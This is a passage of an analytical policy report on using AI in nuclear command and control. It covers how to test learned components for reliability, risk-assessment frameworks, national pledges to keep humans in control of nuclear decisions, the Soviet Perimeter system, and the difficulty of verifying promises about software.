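Experiments offer some support for this approach. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti, who found that the best designs get people to engage critically with a tool's output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially for people who know little about AI. But the choices in the table are mostly inferred from such findings, and researchers would have to test them on warning crews.

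Displaying a probability would prevent one kind of misunderstanding. In an example from McDonnell and colleagues, a leader asks an AI whether there is evidence that an enemy nuclear attack is "likely". For the AI, "likely" means a probability above 50%, so it answers yes, but the leader takes the word to mean something closer to certainty. If the answer were "55%, based on one satellite", the leader would at least know to ask about the radars.

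McDonnell and colleagues expect people who rely on AI every day to become worse at noticing its failures and at gathering information without it. Exercises with the tool switched off would help staff keep their skills, and exercises in which it gives wrong advice would remind them that it can fail.

Most of this checking has to happen before the warning reaches the President, who could not examine sensor data and choose a response in seven minutes. The humans in the loop who matter most for catching a technical error are therefore the warning officers and the President's advisers. They need the authority to say they are unsure, and the President must be willing to listen.

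A country can also reduce the pressure by changing its forces. Lin notes that a country without silo-based missiles would have less to fear from a false warning, because it would have no such missiles to launch before an attack destroyed them. He takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silos. A President who kept the missiles but was prepared to wait out an attack would also gain time, and would know an alarm was false when no warheads arrived.

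## How could anyone show that a learned component is reliable enough?

In a nuclear crisis, people have little time to catch a wrong output, so some learned components would have to be right nearly every time. The United States sets numerical limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion, but these limits apply to weapons, and the methods engineers use to meet them are hard to transfer to software that has learned from data.

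### The standard for weapons

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, gives three design criteria for every US nuclear weapon:

- In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident, such as a plane crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million.
- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

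Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* traces these figures to Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who set them in 1968. An earlier Pentagon study had suggested much looser limits for an accidental explosion, including one in 125 per year for atomic bombs, on the assumption that the public would accept such explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The limits are therefore judgements about acceptable risk, and somebody would have to make a similar judgement for software.

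Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, writes that weapons had been in too few accidents for engineers to calculate a meaningful failure rate. In the late 1960s, Sandia's engineers found in tests that circuit boards and switches behaved unpredictably in fires, so they decided to rely on parts that fail predictably. A "strong link" is a switch that blocks the arming signal until it receives one complex pattern of pulses, and it locks if it receives a wrong one. A "weak link" is a part that the weapon cannot detonate without, and it fails in a fire before the strong link does. Engineers can therefore argue from physics, backed by tests and simulations, that a burning weapon will become unable to detonate.

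The limits don't cover NC3 software because they apply only before a weapon receives its enabling signals. If faulty message software led a crew to enter genuine codes, the weapon would receive those signals and detonate as designed, without breaching any of the three criteria.

Unlike a weapon, a communications network also can't fail safely by going dead. Silence would block a false launch order, but it would also block a real one or a termination order. Weaver thinks command and control could use more fail-safe features, provided they do not hamper legitimate messages. That condition is hard to meet, for the same reason that "always" and "never" conflict elsewhere in NC3.

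### What the public rules require of software

The Department of Defense (2024) requires measures against unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means" that could lead to the launch of a nuclear weapon. This standard covers software but sets no maximum failure rate. The department's instruction for the whole system, *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) System* (2015), is a controlled document that authorised users can read only on a classified network. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any numerical limit applies to the software that handles orders.

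The closest public rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). They cover software that processes data used to target, arm, launch, release or authorise a nuclear weapon. In the stricter reviews, an organisation independent of the developers verifies the software and does not share its safety findings with them. The strictest reviews also check for sabotage. The department's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020) describes a wider certification programme that also covers procedures, equipment and facilities.

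Reviewers have to examine the source code, which should be "intelligible and easily audited" even if another program generated it. The code that runs a neural network may be short and readable, but the network would be hard to certify under this rule because its behavior depends on its weights, which may number in the millions. The Department of the Air Force counts data files that affect a weapon system's operation as software, so the weights would presumably need auditing too.

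The rules are less strict for a component that only passes a signal along. If encryption protects the signal and the component can't interpret or meaningfully change it, the Air Force considers the component to have no safety impact. A learned program that chose radio frequencies for encrypted orders might qualify. But the definition of safety impact mainly covers the "never" half of the always/never requirement. It doesn't mention blocking a launch order, although software that could block a command to make a weapon safe counts as critical.

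### How many trials it takes

Without a readable program or a physical argument, engineers have to rely on trials. Suppose a component completes *N* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

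*p* ≈ 3/*N*

A component with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all the trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate of at most one in a million from 3 million to about 4.7 million. The component's true failure rate may be much lower than that, but the trials can't show it.

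Computers can run millions of software trials quickly, but tests with real crews and equipment are rare. Hayes reports that the Air Force simulates Minuteman launches twice a year and tests launch control from an aircraft about once a year. If each test counted as one trial and none failed for 50 years, there would be about 150 trials, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 3/150, or 2%.

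STRATCOM's follow-on tests have an easier goal than ruling out a one-in-a-million failure. Under the instruction that Hayes analyses, they are meant to detect whether a weapon's reliability or accuracy has fallen by a set amount since the previous year, which takes far fewer trials. STRATCOM withheld the figure for how many tests are required. Flight tests should also start with an exercise emergency action message where feasible, so that they cover the chain from message to weapon.

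### Why the trials can't be representative

The 3/*N* bound holds only if the trials resemble the conditions in which people will use the component. Nobody has data from a nuclear attack on a modern command network. Peacetime data are plentiful, but a crisis would bring more traffic, damaged links, tired operators and an enemy trying to cause failures.

For example, suppose a model reads 3 million messages without an error, and 3,000 of them come from exercises that imitate a crisis. The upper bound on its error rate is one in a million for all messages, but one in 1,000 for crisis messages. If the exercises are unlike a real war, the trials give no bound for wartime.

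Repeating messages can also make a test look larger than it is. If the 3 million messages are 30,000 different ones repeated 100 times each, the engineer learns nothing new about a deterministic model from the repeats. The test then has only 30,000 useful trials, and the bound is one in 10,000.

Engineers can simulate as many different cases as they want, but the bound then applies only to performance in the simulator. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of radio interference that would affect 1% of wartime messages and always make the component fail. The component could pass 3 billion simulated trials and still fail on 1% of messages in a war.

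This problem is older than machine learning. Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis in which Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, argued that any single figure for connectivity would depend on so many assumptions that it would be nearly useless. Links would fail and recover during an attack, aircraft would move in and out of range, and backup batteries would run down. Operators would also improvise, and rehearsing this in peacetime would weaken the procedures that guard against unauthorised orders.

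Fixed-rule software also lacks wartime data, but engineers can at least work out from its rules what it would do in a war.

### Unexplained outputs and retraining

Engineers can't check a learned component's reasoning by reading its weights. Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that machine learning on its own finds correlations, not causes. A component can therefore pass its tests for the wrong reason. A program meant to recognise jamming might instead have learned to recognise the jamming equipment used in exercises, and would then miss an enemy's jammer.

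Learned components are also harder to repair than ordinary software. When ordinary software fails, an engineer can often find the faulty line, correct it and work out which other inputs it affected. To repair a learned component, engineers usually retrain it on more examples, which changes many weights at once and may introduce errors in cases it used to handle correctly.

Strictly, trials run before a component is retrained apply only to the old version. If each trial takes a second, 3 million take 35 days, so developers who retrain a component every month would never finish testing it. The Department of the Air Force allows a lighter review for some updates, but only if developers leave the nuclear code unchanged and safety officials think the update is unlikely to affect nuclear functions. Retraining a component that interprets orders would probably not qualify.

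Developers can avoid this by freezing the weights, but a frozen component may become less accurate as equipment ages or an enemy changes tactics. They would then have to choose between a tested component that is out of date and a current one that has been through few trials.

### Linked components and shared faults

One learned component may use another's output as its input. For example, one program might estimate the quality of each radio link, and a second might use those estimates to choose routes. If developers retrain the first program, the second receives estimates unlike those it was tested on, even though it hasn't changed itself. With ten linked components and three versions of each in service, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. Engineers could approve only a few of them, but every site would then have to update on schedule.

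Two components might seem to offer a shortcut. Weaver explains that weapon designers multiply the failure rates of independent safety systems, so two systems that each fail once in 1,000 times give a combined rate of one in a million. Testing each system takes only 3,000 clean trials. But if a shared fault makes both fail once in 10,000 times, the combined rate is

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0001

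which is about 100 times worse than one in a million. To rule out such a fault by testing, engineers would have to run the two systems together about 3 million times, so they would save nothing.

Weapon designers use physical differences to argue that their safety systems are independent. For example, the two strong links in a weapon respond to different patterns. But even physical devices can share weaknesses. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

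Learned components may share weaknesses that are harder to see. Two companies might have trained their programs on the same recordings, or started from the same published model. A fault common to both programs could then matter more than the quality of each one, as with a shared controller on several radio paths.

### What engineers can add to trials

A formal proof uses logic to show that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, not just a tested sample. It suits a fixed format check, because engineers can specify exactly which messages the program should accept. For a learned component, they can prove narrower properties, such as that a tiny change in signal strength will never change its output from "lightning" to "jamming". But they can't prove that the component recognises jamming in general, because nobody has a mathematical definition that covers every kind.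 If someone had one, engineers could probably write it as a fixed rule instead of using a learned component.

Fixed rules around a model, such as a list of people whom a routing program must keep connected, can limit the harm from its mistakes. Engineers can test the rules or prove that they hold, so they don't have to trust the model on those points. But the model could still make a poor choice that the rules allow, such as sending reports over a link that is about to fail.

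Developers can also run a component on live data without giving it any authority. They log its outputs, and engineers compare them with what operators did and what happened next. This exposes the component to real equipment at little risk, but it is slow. At 1,000 decisions a day, 3 million trials take about eight years. This method also can't fully test a program whose decisions change the conditions it operates in. For example, a routing program that sends traffic to a quiet link may overload that link, but the overload won't occur in a test that only logs the program's decisions.

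Manual fallback means that people can do the job if the component fails. Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 uses, and operators notice and take over successfully in 99% of those cases. Then one use in 100,000 ends in failure. To show that operators succeed 99% of the time, the armed forces would need about 300 drills without a failure. Fallback works best if the component stops completely, because everyone notices. It helps little if the component gives a plausible wrong answer, or if the war room has two minutes to send an order and the manual method takes five.

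### A numerical ceiling for accidental launch

A government could also set a limit for the whole system and leave designers to decide how to meet it. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million per year. They take the idea from the regulation of nuclear power stations. In 1986 the US regulator set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

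Under their proposal, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that follows an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose an AI system produces a false report of an attack once a year. If automatic cross-checks miss one false report in 100, warning officers miss one in 100 of the rest, and a leader orders a launch in one in 100 of the cases that remain, the annual risk is

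0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million, ten times the proposed ceiling. Designers would have to strengthen a safeguard or remove the AI system.

Supporting each figure of one in 100 in an event tree takes only about 300 trials without a failure. But multiplying the figures assumes that each one still holds after the earlier safeguards have failed. A false report that deceived the cross-checks would probably be unusually convincing to the officers too. The leader's figure is even harder to establish, because no drill can make a President believe that a real attack is under way. Saltini and Pan concede that countries may be unable to quantify these risks with confidence, but they think the attempt would still be useful because it would show that a promise of human control is inadequate on its own.

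### Four ways to decide where AI may go

Other specialists have proposed criteria for where AI may be used that do not require calculating a failure rate first. Hays sorts uses by how bad the consequences could be. His high-risk group includes strikes without human authorisation, launch decisions driven by unverified models, and software that detects a forged signal and automatically triggers retaliation. Rerouting messages, helping to choose targets, and sorting information for command centres are medium risk. Predictive maintenance, routine monitoring and training simulators are low risk. He calls the levels "illustrative" and separately recommends independent audits and tests in which people try to make the system fail.

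Lin gives six conditions that make a use less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies already use AI for something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- There is a clear right answer to compare it with.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- Something independent of the AI can limit the damage if it fails.

He thinks a use makes more sense the more of the conditions it meets, but he doesn't combine them into a score because they measure different things.

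The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that evaluators measure how often a system confidently states something false, using data similar to what it would handle in service. Evaluators would also observe operators using the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on it. The Pentagon's chief AI office and STRATCOM would apply the framework, with stricter oversight of uses where a failure could directly affect escalation or the credibility of deterrence. The memo does not set a passing score, so someone would still have to decide what rate of false statements is acceptable.

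The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to examine whole nuclear systems. Its *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes periodic reviews that look for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. A government can conduct one without negotiating with anyone. According to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a US advisory committee reported on nuclear fail-safe measures in 1992, and Congress required a new independent review in a defence act passed in December 2021. That review ended in 2024.

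Isabelle Williams argues in a September 2026 article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that reviews must now account for AI. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as intended and that engineers can test them adequately, but she doubts that either assumption still holds. She also notes that most developers of advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the technology. A review team would need both kinds of expertise.

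### Three uses compared

The table applies the four approaches to three uses. Hays rates the first two himself, and the other entries are inferences from the published criteria.

| Use | Hays | Lin | Federation of American Scientists | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting radio failures | Low risk | Can meet all six conditions | Lighter oversight, but tests of whether technicians rely on it too much | Look for one fault that it could miss in many radios |
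| Rerouting messages | Medium risk | Clearly meets one, and up to three if fixed paths remain | Stricter oversight and simulated attacks | Look for commanders it could cut off |
| Checking an order's format | Not listed | Meets three | Stricter oversight and tests for false outputs | Look for real orders it could reject and false ones it could accept |

Predicting radio failures would be the easiest use to justify under all four approaches. Technicians have time to test a radio before they replace it, and companies already use similar tools. But the risk depends on what people do with the predictions. If the armed forces used them to cancel inspections, as they might with missile silos, a missed fault could stay in many receivers until an order failed to arrive. Hays's table would still list this as predictive maintenance, but it would count as riskier under Lin's conditions, because mistakes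 would have worse consequences and inspections would no longer limit the damage.

The approaches also differ on rerouting. Companies already use software to manage network traffic, so rerouting clearly meets one of Lin's conditions. It meets two more if the armed forces keep fixed paths that work without the AI and carry a copy of every order. Hays gives the task a medium rating whether or not those paths exist. The Federation's tests would show how a controller responds to a simulated attack, but they might not reveal a problem that arises only when the controller interacts with other programs. A fail-safe review could look for such problems, but it would probably happen too rarely to examine every new version.

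Checking an order's format is the hardest case to classify. It meets three of Lin's conditions, as many as rerouting with fixed paths does: it has an exact right answer, businesses routinely automate similar checks, and a fixed-rule program could take over if the AI failed. But crews have only about two minutes to authenticate an order and prepare to launch, and a mistake could block a genuine order or help a false one get through. Hays's table doesn't include the task, but by his definition a component that could wrongly accept a launch order would be in the high-risk group.

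Hays's table and Lin's conditions don't cover whether a fixed rule could do the job. An older report, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer by urging the United States to prioritise research on approaches with low technical risk. A fixed rule is clearly better for a format check because engineers can prove it correct. Nobody can list all the signs that a radio part is about to break, so machine learning can help there, and technicians can test its predictions.

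## What limits on AI have nuclear-armed states accepted?

China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said publicly that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These political statements do not bind governments as a treaty would. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. Few of the statements cover how a launch order reaches the crews, and almost none cover force management.

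### Pledges from 2022 to 2025

In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The promise seems to cover force direction, because warning and planning inform such decisions and the war room and crews execute them. But the three governments did not define "critical", so a government could argue that software choosing a radio path isn't critical because the order also travels by other paths.

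The Biden administration repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October and applied it to decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. None of the other pledges covers decisions to end nuclear use as clearly. But a posture review states one administration's policy, and a later president can replace it without Congress's approval.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This brought in China, but the wording was narrower than in 2022, when it also covered informing and executing the decision. The 2024 wording would still be met if software changed the order after a human had made the decision.

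A month later, Congress addressed transmission directly in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The text, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, sets a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists three ways AI could do so, which are affecting how weapons systems function, interfering with "the validation of communications from command authorities", and weakening the principle that people must act to carry out the President's decisions. Validation is close to authentication, so that wording does not cover changes made before officers attach the codes, although the general reference to safeguards might.

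Section 1638 is also weak as law. Congress wrote that AI "should not" compromise safeguards, and the quoted passage contains no compliance test or penalty. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the section's title as a "sense of Congress". Such provisions usually express an opinion and create no duty.

In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, describes it as the first US policy on AI in NC3, but this overlooks the 2022 posture review. Encode also says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. On that reading, Congress has allowed AI on the links that carry orders, subject to a condition.

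STRATCOM's policy rests on what its commanders tell Congress, such as General Cotton's assurances in 2025 that a human would stay in the loop.

Congress has since put more effort into encouraging military AI. According to Lawfare, the defence act of December 2025 contains a title on AI and other emerging technologies, and repeated statements about the importance of using AI in the armed forces. A Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* also favours rapid adoption, but would bar the Defense Department from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". That would clearly forbid software that fires a missile by itself, but it might not cover software that writes or relays the order.

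### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the rule both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only the launch of a "major military operation".

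The difference matters for force management because taking a bomber off alert for repair is a military decision but doesn't launch an operation. A nuclear strike would fall under either version, though Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the reported remarks. He also spoke of humans being "involved", which is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi had agreed on.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says China and the United States should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and doesn't mention military or nuclear AI.

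Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The public therefore has only Bessent's spoken summary, in two versions, and a Chinese text that does not confirm either version.

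Trump and Xi also held talks with President Putin that day, the first three-way meeting of its kind. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported that the leaders announced agreements on nuclear risks. But EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) describes the agreements' language as general, with no specific steps to carry them out.

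### Where the pledges leave gaps

The table applies the wording of each text to the parts of NC3 that matter here.

| Text | Decision to use | Sending the order | Stopping a strike | Force management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and US paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes, where "critical" | Not named | No |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Yes, where "critical" | Yes | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
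| Section 1638, 2024 | Assumes that the President decides | Names validation | Not named | Only how weapons function |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 (Bessent's account) | Yes, as a major operation | No | No | Only if "any" decision counts |

A country could keep all of these promises and still let a model choose which missile silos to leave uninspected, write the readiness report or control entry to a weapons store. Section 1638 comes closest to restricting such uses, because a missed fault can stop a weapon from working.

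Governments have reasons to leave force management out of these limits. Many of its uses carry little risk, and a ban broad enough to cover the dangerous ones might also cover software for ordering spare parts. Leaving transmission out of the two understandings with China is harder to defend, because a promise that a human will decide does little good if the crews receive a different order from the one that person gave.

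### The other nuclear-armed states

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as countries that have made policy commitments to limit AI in NC3. It does not list Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel.

Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use for its president. India's 2003 doctrine allows only civilian political leaders to authorise retaliation, and in Pakistan the decision belongs to the National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs. These rules specify who may decide, but they don't restrict the software that informs the decision or transmits it.

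North Korea has moved away from such limits. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command and control system. The law does not mention machines, so "automatically" may mean that officers have standing orders to fire. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a limit on the software that controls them.

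### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union's Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, is the best-known system for sending launch orders without the country's leaders. It entered service in the 1980s. Its designers wanted to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership in Moscow.

Western accounts agree on the main steps. Someone in authority switches the system on during a crisis. It then monitors radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detects one, it checks its communications link to the leadership. If the link is down, it treats the leaders as dead and passes launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Nicholas Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Schwartz and Horowitz's source, adds that the bunker could launch command rockets, which in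 flight would radio coded orders to the surviving weapons.

So detection, the check on the link and the transfer of authority are automatic, while people switch the system on and decide whether to fire. Fixed rules could handle all the automatic steps, so nothing in these accounts requires machine learning.

Writers disagree about whether a fully automatic version of Perimeter, without people in the bunker, ever existed. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman concludes that Soviet planners considered one and rejected it. Much of what outsiders know comes from a few former insiders, and Russia has published no technical description. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. How far Russia has changed it since then is not public.

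Perimeter could make a hasty launch less likely. A leader who trusts the system can wait to see whether a warning is false, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader's survival. The system becomes dangerous if its two automatic tests fail together. An accidental warhead explosion near a command post could set off the sensors and cut the link, and the official in the bunker would then hold launch authority that no living leader had meant to give away.

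Perimeter also shows the weakness of the 2024 wording. It would arguably satisfy a promise to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because a human decides whether to fire, even though a machine chose that human. It would fit less easily with the 2022 promise, since detecting the attack is surely critical to informing the decision.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two Americans whose articles Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, argue that the United States may need a similar system, with an automated response based on AI, because faster and stealthier weapons leave too little time to respond.

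### Would automation make a threat more believable?

A state might also want automation to threaten others. Threats against a nuclear-armed opponent are hard to make convincing, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer might work in the same way, since fear of the consequences would not stop it from launching.

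They tested this idea on members of the British public and on Members of Parliament (MPs). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read an explicit nuclear threat. In some versions humans kept control of the launch, and in others AI would launch a weapon automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In the first experiment, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat of either kind.

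The table shows how much difference automation made, compared with an explicit threat under human control.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
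| Expected chance of accidental use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The first experiment was the most likely to show an effect of automation, because participants read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence from the later two experiments. They also expected an automated threat to make the British public more hostile to Russia and more supportive of military spending than a human-controlled threat would, but found no significant effect on either.

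The results for MPs matter most, because MPs are closer to real decisions. They were less willing to defy an automated threat, although they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine. The effect was small, at 0.18 points on the original seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz later wrote in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but only the second finding holds for the MPs.

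The participants also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government might not have that confirmation, so a leader making the threat would have to persuade the opponent that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt could weaken the threat. The experiments are therefore modest evidence that automation could tempt a state that wants to coerce others, if it can prove that it has automated.

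### Can anyone verify a promise about software?

Lin argues that if a state promised not to automate, other countries could not check whether it had kept those limits on its software. A message terminal looks the same from outside whether it runs fixed rules or a learned component. Missile silos, by contrast, are large enough to photograph from space, and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year before it expired in February 2026.

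Inspectors could try to record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code calculated from the whole file, and check it against the installed software on later visits. If a country had 250 terminals and secretly installed banned software on 25, inspectors who arrived unannounced and checked ten at random would have about a two in three chance of finding it. With a day's notice, the country could reinstall the approved version everywhere, and the chance would fall to zero. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show what the approved program does. Inspectors would need the source code or the model's weights to find out, and these could help their own country attack the network.

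Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI in general. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would not be out of date within months. Much military AI also began as commercial technology, so governments could cite testing standards that are already partly public without revealing secret programmes. Citing these standards would make an agreement easier to write, but it wouldn't address Lin's concern, because a country could agree to a standard and then ignore it.

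Other proposals do not require full verification. They have a precedent in the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to maintain their safeguards against accidental and unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. The agreement gave neither side a right to inspect the other's safeguards.

A declaration could name particular steps, for example by promising that no machine-learning component will check authentication codes or rewrite an order. Foreign governments could not confirm that the country kept this promise, but its own legislators, auditors and officers could hold it to its word, perhaps through a fail-safe review. Declarations about force management might be easier for outsiders to check. If a country announced that 16 bombers would come out of maintenance in the same week, satellites could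 show whether the activity matched the announcement, whatever software had planned it.

Shared definitions would prevent governments from agreeing to the same sentence while meaning different things. Governments would have to agree on whether AI includes fixed rules, whether "control" requires more than "involvement", and whether the decision to use nuclear weapons ends when a leader gives the order or when the crews receive it. Perimeter would make a good test case. If negotiators could not agree on whether it keeps a human in control, their wording would be too loose. Definitions would clarify what counts as a violation but would not help detect one.

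Crisis links deal with the consequences of a failure. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If the channel reached the officers who watch for nuclear attack, one country could use it to explain that a sudden bomber movement was only maintenance, or that a fault had caused a strange transmission. Both countries would have to staff it constantly and be able to verify who was calling. It would help least after an accidental launch, when the leader receiving the call would have half an hour at most to decide whether to believe it.
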